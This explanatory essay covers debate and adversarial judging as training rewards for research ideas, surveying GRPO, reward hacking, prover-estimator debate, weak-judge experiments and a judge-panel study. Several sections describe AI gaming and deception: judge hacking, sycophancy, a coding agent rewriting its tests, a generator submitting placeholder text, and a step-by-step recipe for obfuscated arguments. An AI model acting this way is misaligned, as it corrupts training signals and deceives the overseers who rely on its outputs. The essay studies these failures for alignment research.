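# Debate and adversarial judging as training rewards for research ideas and other open-ended outputs

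## What does it mean to train a model on a judge's verdict?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters determine the probability of each possible next token. Developers first fit these parameters to a large amount of existing text. Most then use reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

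For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compute the reward. No such program exists for a research proposal or a long piece of analysis, so developers ask a second language model, the judge, to assess the output, and they turn its verdict into a number. In debate and similar methods, other models discuss or attack the output before the verdict, and the reward depends on how the output fares. The model being trained is called the generator.

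### The training loop

One round of training goes roughly like this.

1. The trainer takes a prompt, say a research question, and samples several outputs from the generator. Eight is a common number. Sampling involves chance, so the outputs differ.
2. A program or a judge gives each output a reward.
3. The trainer compares each reward with the others in the group. The result, positive or negative, is the output's advantage.
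4. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less so. A larger advantage means a harder push.
5. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

The loop never supplies an example of a good answer, so it can only strengthen what the generator already produces some of the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that if a model never produces a correct answer, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce.

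The comparison in step 3 has a standard formula. It comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. Take an output i with reward Rᵢ, in a group whose rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Suppose a judge votes several times on each of four research ideas, and the ideas win 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the votes. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.18, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best idea becomes more probable and the worst less probable. The two in the middle have no effect, although each won half the votes. In a weaker group, the same 50% would have given a positive advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that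 GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group.

Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial. It leaves the aim of training unchanged and makes the updates less noisy, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. It also removes the need for the second network that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains to estimate the expected reward.

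Because the formula divides by σ, it would have produced the same advantages if the four ideas had won 52%, 50%, 50% and 48% of the votes. A two-point lead, which may be only luck in the judge's votes, would then push the model as hard as a 25-point lead. Liu and colleagues object to the division for a different reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), keeps the subtraction but drops this division. It also drops a division by output length, which gave long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones. However, Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a whole group is strongest when the group splits evenly, even with the division by σ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving the strongest signal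 on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of a single output's advantage but not of the whole group's update.

With or without the division, the method needs differences within the group. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, there is no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed there is no failure to move away from. The formula then comes out as zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, so the prompt contributes nothing. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) spells this out and adds that GRPO accepts any numerical reward, whatever its source. A judge's verdict can therefore go straight into the loop, but a judge who gives every proposal seven out of ten is useless for training, even if seven is the right mark for each of them. What the loop uses is the judge's ability to tell apart several answers to the same question. (Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 produce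 unanimous groups especially often.)

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an answer key or a program. The checker may compare a final answer with the reference answer, run tests on code, or confirm that a text follows a required format. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from a model's judgement.

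A rule that compares final answers works equally well throughout training. A learned reward model can become less reliable, because it is accurate only for outputs similar to those it learned from, and training moves the generator away from them. Liu and colleagues say this is why training on learned rewards usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, while training on rule-based checks can omit it.

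RLVR looks preferable where it is available, but many tasks don't allow it. *RLAC* (2025), a paper on training with an adversarial critic, formalizes the problem. Each prompt has a set of requirements, and an output is correct only if it meets all of them. A mathematics problem with a reference answer has one requirement. A biography has one for each factual claim, and a checker can verify them all with some effort. A program has one for every input it might receive, which is too many to list. Even with a complete list, someone would have to decide how much each requirement counts, and the right weights vary by prompt.

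Research ideas are even harder to judge. Whether an idea is new depends on everything others have already published, and it may take months of work to find out whether it works. Two excellent proposals for the same question may have no step in common, so a reference proposal cannot serve as an answer key the way a number can. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) still uses a reference to train a model to propose research ideas. Its judges check whether each idea matches the core method of a paper accepted at a leading conference. This gives them something definite to compare against, but it also means they reject good ideas that differ from the paper's method.

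In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) name open-ended research, summaries of long documents and trade-offs between values as tasks without an answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two members of the team, call such tasks "fuzzy" in a blog post of the same title. They consider even coding partly fuzzy, because tests can show that code runs but not that anyone will be able to maintain it. People can't practically grade these tasks either, since a single attempt at a long one can run to millions of tokens.

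Kenton and colleagues nonetheless run their experiments in mathematics. They withhold the answer key during training, use a judge's verdict as the reward, and then use the key to measure the effect of training. That last step is impossible on an open-ended task, which has no answer key. This is why most of the controlled evidence about judges as a source of reward comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked without a judge.

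### Reward hacking, precision and recall

A call centre pays its staff a bonus for every call they close within five minutes. Some learn to solve callers' problems faster, while others learn to hang up on anyone whose problem looks difficult. Both raise the number of quick calls, so a manager who sees only that number cannot tell which is happening.

Hanging up is reward hacking, which raises the reward but fails to improve, or even worsens, what the reward was meant to measure. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the language model behaviours that judges tend to reward by mistake. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. Both the generator and a critic that argues before the judge can do it. With an answer key, we can see accuracy fall while the reward keeps rising, but without one we see only the rising reward, which looks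 like success.

Models can also exploit the rewards in RLVR. For example, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a coding agent might rewrite the tests it has to pass. They suspect that a model optimised strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is, will find the source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. This is a hypothesis, but in every set-up they tried, a single model trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge.

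Two standard measures describe how often a judge is wrong and in which direction. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 research ideas, 30 of which experts think should be accepted.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea deserves acceptance | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Idea does not deserve it | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted ideas that deserve acceptance, here 18 of 20, or 0.90. Recall is the share of deserving ideas that the judge accepts, here 18 of 30, or 0.60. The two undeserving ideas that the judge accepted are false acceptances.

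In training, wrongly rejecting an idea misses a chance to learn, while wrongly accepting one makes the generator more likely to repeat whatever fooled the judge. Salimi and colleagues therefore prioritize precision and accept low recall. But a judge that rejects nearly everything gives the same verdict to every idea in most groups, and the generator learns nothing from those groups.

A judge's precision also depends on the set of outputs it is measured on, and training changes that set. Suppose the two false acceptances in the table share a trick of wording that fools the judge, and the generator learns to use it in 20 of the 70 undeserving ideas. The judge has not changed and still accepts the same 18 good ideas, but it now accepts those 20 as well, so its precision drops from 0.90 to 18 of 38, or 0.47.

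### Debate as a training game, and three designs

The proposal to train models through argument goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. In its zero-sum game, two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by self-play, as AlphaZero learned Go, and the hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie. To save human time, the paper already allows for a trained model that predicts the human's verdict and judges most of the debates.

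In the 2018 proposal, debate is mainly a way to train a better model, though people often picture it as a way to question finished models by having two of them argue. After training, the agent can state its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also use debate this way. In their version, one debater, Alice, proposes a solution and the other, Bob, criticises it. At deployment, they keep only Alice's first response.

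Later work has produced several ways of turning argument into a reward. Three designs cover the main possibilities.

| Design | Who argues | Who decides | Which models training updates | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders who deliberate (Salimi and colleagues) | Two "Analysts" discuss whether the idea matches a published one | An "Evaluator" reads their discussion | The generator only | 0 or 1 |
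| A critic who argues before a judge (Kenton and colleagues) | The critic attacks the generator's solution; in one variant the generator replies | A weaker judge model, which votes eight times | One model, which plays both generator and critic | Generator: share of votes won, r. Critic: 1 − r |
| A critic whose objection a validator checks (*RLAC*) | The critic names one requirement that the output probably fails | An external tool, such as a fact checker or a test run | Generator and critic | Generator 1 and critic 0 if the output passes the check; the reverse if it fails |

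Each design reduces an exchange of arguments to a single number per output before using it to train the generator. In the Kenton design, if the generator wins six of eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. *RLAC* uses its ones and zeros in direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO. This method pairs an output that passed its check with one that failed, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Like GRPO, it depends on differences between outputs, because a set of outputs that all pass yields no pairs.

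Salimi and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both call their designs "debate", which causes some confusion. Salimi's Analysts challenge each other because they are prompted to. Neither is rewarded for winning, and their parameters stay fixed. The idea comes from work on evaluation, such as ChatEval, in which several models discuss a text to grade it more accurately. Kenton's critic belongs to the line of work that began in 2018. Each vote it takes from the generator adds to its reward, and training makes it better at taking votes.

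## Why should argument help a judge to score an output?

Argument can help a judge because deciding whether a fault named by a critic is real is usually easier than finding faults unaided. The case for basing training rewards on argument depends on this difference, which is more likely to hold for a mathematics problem than for a research idea.

### The 2018 argument

Irving and colleagues build their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this.

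1. A false answer has a flaw somewhere.
2. An opponent as able as the answerer can find the flaw.
3. A judge too weak to find the flaw can still recognise it once the opponent points to it.
4. A false answer therefore loses, and an agent that wants to win does best to give a true one.

Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can add, and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes. Under the rules of the debate, Alice must also say how many of her primes are below 500. Her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After about ten splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge checks. If Alice had said 168 at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

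The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument. Bob needs to find only one flaw, however many good points Alice has made. Irving and colleagues state the result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks one answer and its supporting evidence can settle the problems in a class called NP. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and human judges aren't algorithms.

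"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and then took turns revealing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. A search program chose the moves, so neither debater was trained. The players also couldn't lie about a pixel, which gave the honest player a much bigger advantage than it would have in a debate in words.

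### Does the argument hold for a research idea?

A researcher might propose training a small model to spot errors in a larger model's medical summaries. A critic could object that an earlier paper already did this, that 40 test summaries are too few, or that hospitals have no use for such a tool.

The proposal is neither true nor false, and even a dull proposal can consist entirely of true sentences, so it may have no flaw of the kind that Alice's count had. Irving and colleagues address this by having the judge compare answers. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a poor suggestion loses to a better one, and its flaw is that the better one exists. This requires an opponent who offers a rival answer. A critic who only attacks the proposal can call it dull without having to offer a more interesting one.

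Even excellent proposals have plenty of flaws, so a single flaw doesn't settle the matter as a single error does in the prime debate. Someone has to weigh the small test set against everything else in the proposal. Irving and colleagues recognize that debate has difficulty with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also say that debate combines different considerations well when a simple operation such as addition is enough, but that it's unclear whether it does so in general. It isn't obvious that a judge can score a proposal by adding up its novelty, feasibility and importance.

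The opponent may be unable to find the flaw that matters. Two copies of the same model are equally able, but both may be unable to tell whether the error-spotting model would work until someone builds it. Irving and colleagues would let an agent admit ignorance if it can also persuade the judge that ignorance is justified. This is sensible, but for most new ideas the honest outcome would then be that nobody knows, which is not enough to base a reward on.

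Some objections are easier for a judge to check than others. A weak judge who is given the earlier paper can check whether it describes the same method. Judging whether hospitals would use the tool takes experience and taste, so the judge may simply side with whoever writes better. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

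The conclusion that honesty is rewarded also may not hold for a critic whose reward is one minus the generator's. In the 2018 game, both agents choose which answer to defend and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The critic can't choose its side, so when the idea is excellent, it can either lose honestly or try to win by exaggerating.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the prime debate because he could count the primes himself and so knew which half was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano studied debates where the opponent lacked that knowledge. They had people debate physics questions, and found that a debater with a wrong answer could often build an argument so large that neither side could locate its fatal error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

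Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. A quick test shows that it has some. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, by picking a number X and asserting that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these assertions must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They give a recipe for less conspicuous ones:

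- Choose a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
- Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports your answer.
- Do the same for the sub-claim, and keep going.

After many rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has made several plausible false claims that the opponent can't tell from the true ones.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, since honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments about physics as trees of claims. In each, around 30 claims covered less than half of the argument, and the largest disagreement between the two sides was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% certain. Whether or not a long argument is honest, one debater says that an error is unlikely, the other says that there is probably one somewhere, and almost every step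 the judge checks turns out to be fine.

They also point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could verify. This seems especially true of research, where an experienced scientist may rightly doubt a plan without being able to say which step will fail. A judge who insists on a specific flaw will then side with the plan.

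### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed one unrealistic assumption of the 2018 theory, that the honest side can carry out an exponential number of computing steps. Its protocols avoid obfuscation, but they require the debater to write out the full argument in a form that a human could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates and has the opponent estimate how likely each part of the argument is to contain an error, instead of finding the error.

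1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the next question. The process repeats until the question is simple enough for a human to judge.

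In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for a claim is too high or too low. The prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims imply an error in that direction, and loses if they imply an error in the other direction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

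Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody knows which. In the older game, the opponent had to find the false one. Here the estimator can report that one of the ten is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points, and the prover earns little.

The guarantee depends on a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. By the same definition, a chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10.

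With d + 1 levels of questions, counting the last one, an honest prover with stable arguments expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question. The estimator can hold a prover that is right on a share p of questions to an average of at most

p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, perfect honesty earns at least 0.0156, while being right three times in four earns at most 0.0117 plus η. The prover gains by being right more often, but the difference is small, so training needs many debates to pick it up.

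If an honest argument is unstable, the prover may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. A dishonest prover still can't win on average. They suggest that the protocol may suit science based on noisy evidence, while a proof-checking program could handle mathematical proofs. A research proposal resembles the drug studies if it has several independent reasons to succeed, but it resembles the chain if it depends on a single untested assumption.

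There is some distance between this theorem and a working reward. Its guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, of a size that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, but not that training would find it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a small model with the protocol and got no truthful reasoning from it. An earlier preprint of the theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which the version of July 2026 corrects. And beyond a solution to obfuscation, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls for good human input and guarantees that the models explore enough during training. (UK AISI is the British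 government's AI Security Institute.)

### Can debaters learn from the verdicts?

Most of this theory assumes that the debaters know what will convince the judge, but during training they have to work it out from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies that problem. A generator (the "Proposer") answers a series of yes-or-no questions and argues for each answer, while a critic (the "Responder") replies. The judge then gives a verdict, but the debaters never see the true answer. They know a set of possible judges and have to discover which one they face. Every judge in the set is sound, meaning that the true answer always has some line of argument that no reply can defeat. The measure of success is how few wrong answers the generator gives.

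Lechner and colleagues show exactly when learning succeeds if the debaters cooperate. For any set of judges, they define a debate learning dimension, d. It is the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters with a deterministic strategy can guarantee not to exceed. If d is infinite, no such strategy can guarantee a finite limit on mistakes.

Debaters that pursue their own objectives can do much worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the generator can make either a decisive argument or an empty one, without knowing which is which. After the decisive argument, the judge returns the true answer whatever the critic says, but after the empty one, the judge adopts whichever answer the critic names. If the critic always names the generator's own answer, a generator that starts with the wrong answer and the empty argument wins, so it has no reason to change and stays wrong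 forever. It starts this way one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of its answers are wrong.

Such a critic is optimal by one common standard, even though it looks absurd. The standard rates critics by the number of rounds they lose in the worst case, and all critics score the same on it because a generator that is always right and argues well beats them all. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose to rate the critic by its regret, which counts only the lost rounds that it could have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the generator's regret plus the critic's. In the example, a critic that always contradicts the generator has no regret, and the expected number of wrong answers drops to at most 1.5, however long the debate goes on.

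I don't expect this exact failure in practice, because reinforcement learning rewards a critic for its average results, and a critic wins more often by contradicting than by echoing.

The other results are harder to dismiss. In one example, every possible judge agrees on the answers to all questions but one, so cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Opposing debaters that minimise their regret can still get half the answers wrong, because the generator chooses answers to win the judge's verdict, even when it could know the correct ones.

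Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, and a wrong label adds about one mistake in the long run. In debate, there are sets of judges for which each wrong verdict adds a number of mistakes proportional to d. Lechner and colleagues constructed these sets for a proof, so we don't know how often this happens in practice. But judges of research ideas make many errors, and the theory does not guarantee that the errors will average out.

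### Tests with untrained debaters

Early experiments on whether a critic helps a real judge had mixed results. In reading-comprehension tests where only the debaters could see the passage, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate could beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters had helped mainly by quoting evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) later gave weak judges full information on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, and found small gains or none. Some of these comparisons also made consultancy look worse than it is by assigning the adviser a wrong answer to defend.

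*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes both complications. The judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer, and no model has to defend a position it disagrees with. A strong model writes an answer and argues for it. In debate, a second copy of the model acts as critic and decides whether to agree or disagree, while consultancy has no critic. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A program could check every verdict on both kinds of task.

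They score the judge by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore does badly, even if most answers are correct.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain of debate over consultancy, in points | Judge does its own checking, consultancy → debate |
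|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped clearly in the top three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. On the code tasks, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not produce the same gain, so the gain didn't come from extra computation alone.

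Two of the five pairings gained nothing from the critic, even though the strong model was better at checking answers than at solving the tasks in all five. Elasky and colleagues find two conditions that separate the successes from the failures.

A critic can help a judge only if it classifies answers better than the judge does alone. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic.

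The judge also has to check whether the critic's stance is right. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself. In the two failed pairings, this share fell when a critic was added, as the judges began to summarise what the debaters had said.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, describes two of its debates. One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic took part, it pointed out the minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then worked through n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the other debate,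 the critic correctly said that a program failed at n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, cited a special case in the n = 0 row that the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labelling answers, one independent critique may be able to replace a debate and take less computation, though rebuttals could still matter in training.

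The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it covered only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models. The larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt, so it depends partly on wording. Nobody trained the debaters, so the judges never faced a generator or critic that had been trained against them.

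Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, but they haven't tested this. In their pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a valid objection to a step was weak evidence that the answer was wrong. Similarly, a critic can refute the rationale for a research proposal when the experiment is still worth running.

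## How can a panel of deliberating judges reward research ideas?

Salimi and colleagues set the training reward by asking their judges whether a research idea matches one that conference reviewers have already accepted. This is a much narrower question than whether the idea is good, and a judge can answer it by comparing two texts.

### From a published paper to a reward

The training data come from ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Salimi and colleagues kept roughly the better-reviewed half of the papers, removed surveys and papers that only test existing methods, and used 320 of the rest for training.

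1. A language model writes a short research question that states the paper's problem without hinting at its solution. For a paper on a system that proposes research ideas, the question asks how to automate and speed up the generation of such ideas.
2. The generator, a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, sees only the question and proposes eight ideas. Each idea describes a method and leaves out expected results.
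3. Two Analysts compare each idea with the published one. They list the core elements of the published method and note which of them the idea contains, lacks or contradicts. They usually do this for two rounds, and can respond to each other's comments.
4. An Evaluator reads the discussion, summarises each Analyst's position and gives a verdict of its own, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. The trainer turns the eight verdicts into advantages and updates the generator.

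The Analysts and the Evaluator are all GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with different instructions. They must ignore datasets, metrics and experimental set-ups, so the verdict depends only on the method. Fifteen passes through 320 questions produce 38,400 ideas. Each idea requires five judge calls, for a total of about 190,000 calls to a model much larger than the generator.

### Why reward resemblance?

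Salimi and colleagues chose this target because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. Judging whether an idea is new requires knowledge of the literature, while judging whether two ideas match requires only the ideas themselves. The conference's reviewers have already judged the published method to be new and worth reading about, so a generator that arrives at the same method without having seen the paper has found something that experts considered a contribution. The hope is that training on 320 such questions will carry over to questions that nobody has answered yet.

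This reward rejects good ideas that differ from the published one. It may also train the generator mostly to propose the predictable next step, because the generator will earn most of its rewards on questions whose answers more or less follow from the question.

The scheme also depends on the papers being absent from the generator's earlier training data. Salimi and colleagues say they used only papers published after the generator's knowledge cutoff, which they give as September 2024. But the ICLR 2024 papers were online by the time of the conference in May of that year. The earlier training data could have included some of them, in which case a match might come from memory. The papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, don't have this problem, but they are used only for validation and testing.

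### An Analyst changes its mind

Salimi and colleagues illustrate the deliberation with the question of how to make variational estimates of mutual information more flexible and accurate for data with many dimensions. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. It is hard to calculate for complicated data, so researchers often estimate it with variational methods, which replace the true probability distribution with a more manageable one.

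The published paper and the generator's proposal both use normalizing flows, which build a complicated distribution by applying a series of reversible transformations to a simple one. Only the paper gives a theoretical justification and applies the method to the design of experiments.

In the first round, one Analyst noted that the main mechanism matched but several parts of the paper were missing, and leaned towards a reward of 0. The other agreed, but argued that the missing parts only supported the central contribution, and leaned towards 1. In the second round, the first Analyst conceded that it had treated supporting details as requirements and switched to 1. The Evaluator noted their agreement and gave a reward of 1.

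The Analysts agreed on the facts, including the omissions, from the start, and their discussion settled how much the omissions should count. The Evaluator was already instructed to mark a match when some main parts agree and others differ, so it might have given the reward without the discussion.

On Salimi and colleagues' benchmark, the panel wrongly rejects more ideas than a single judge does, so this example, which they present as a wrong rejection corrected by discussion, isn't typical of the panel's effect. The example also shows that a match can be easy to guess, because the question names the family of methods and asks for more flexibility, and normalizing flows are a well-known way to make variational methods more flexible.

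### How accurate is the panel?

The benchmark has 177 triples, each containing a research question, a paper's abstract and a generated idea. The ideas come from several training runs and include some that had fooled earlier judges. Seven experts labelled each triple by majority vote. Salimi and colleagues ran each judge five times on the full set and averaged the results. These results are for the best version of each of the six approaches they tried.

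| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single call that answers match or no match | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Numerical similarity between the texts | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| A checklist of the method's elements | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of key technical terms | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| A staged novelty review, like a conference's | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

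The panel has the perfect precision that Salimi and colleagues aimed for, but it misses 70% of the true matches, which makes it less accurate overall than the single call.

These percentages reflect small numbers of ideas. The panel made no false acceptances, so all its errors, 22% of 177 or about 39, are missed matches. If those 39 are 70% of all matches, the set contains about 55 matches, and the panel accepted about 17 of them. By the same calculation, the single judge accepted about 27 matches and 5 ideas that didn't match. The panel therefore made about five fewer false acceptances than the single judge, but also accepted about ten fewer matches.

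Seventeen correct acceptances in a row are encouraging but don't prove much, because a judge whose acceptances are right 90% of the time would get seventeen in a row about one time in six. Running the panel five times shows that its verdicts are stable, but doesn't test it on any new ideas.

Salimi and colleagues also used the same 177 triples to design the panel. They tried over fifty prompting strategies, tested every change on these triples, and then reported the best strategy's score on them. Some of the changes were responses to tricks in the triples. The reported score is therefore almost certainly too high, and measuring by how much would require new triples. Versions with two, four and six Analysts all reached a precision of 1.00, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky configuration. But all three use prompts refined on the same triples.

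Matches are probably much rarer in training than in the benchmark, where they make up almost a third of the ideas. Salimi and colleagues publish only one reward curve, from a run in which the generator eventually learned to submit placeholder text. The average reward in that run stayed near zero for the first six passes through the data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas match, and the panel accepts 30% of matches and 1% of everything else. It would then reward 6 ideas correctly and about 10 wrongly, a precision of less than 0.4. The benchmark might not reveal a 1% error rate, because it has only about 122 ideas that don't match, and a judge with that error rate would make no mistakes on them nearly three times in ten.

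### Which roles matter?

Salimi and colleagues began with a panel of four. A Moderator kept the discussion on methods, an Analyst broke both ideas into components, a Critic looked for signs of reward hacking and gaps in the Analyst's reasoning, and an Evaluator gave the verdict. They then removed one role at a time and tried different numbers of Analysts. The last two columns below are estimates that assume 55 true matches.

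| Panel | Precision | Recall | Correct acceptances | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four roles, without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 | 18 | 2 |
| Four roles, without the Moderator | 0.977 | 0.205 | 11 | under 1 |
| Four roles, without the Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 | 2 | 0 |
| Four roles, plus another Analyst and Critic | 0.924 | 0.200 | 11 | 1 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 | 20 | 1 |
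| Two Analysts and an Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.300 | 17 | 0 |

Removing the Analyst lowered precision the most, to 0.780. Without a list of each method's parts, the panel accepted ideas that only looked similar. Without the Evaluator, the panel accepted almost nothing, so its perfect precision is based on about two ideas.

The other differences are small. Panels of two and three Analysts differ by about one false acceptance per run, and the larger panel finds more of the matches. This evidence does not clearly show which is better.

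The final design replaces the Critic, the role closest to the opponent in the 2018 debate proposal, with a second Analyst. Adding more criticism to the four-role panel mainly made it reject more true matches. The Analysts question each other, but their instructions ask them to be "analytical and conversational" and to disagree respectfully, and neither has the job of defeating the idea. Salimi and colleagues credit "adversarial cross-examination", but their results point more towards careful comparison by two readers. Careful comparison can't be the whole explanation, because the single judge with a checklist also worked through the method's elements and reached a precision of only 0.80.

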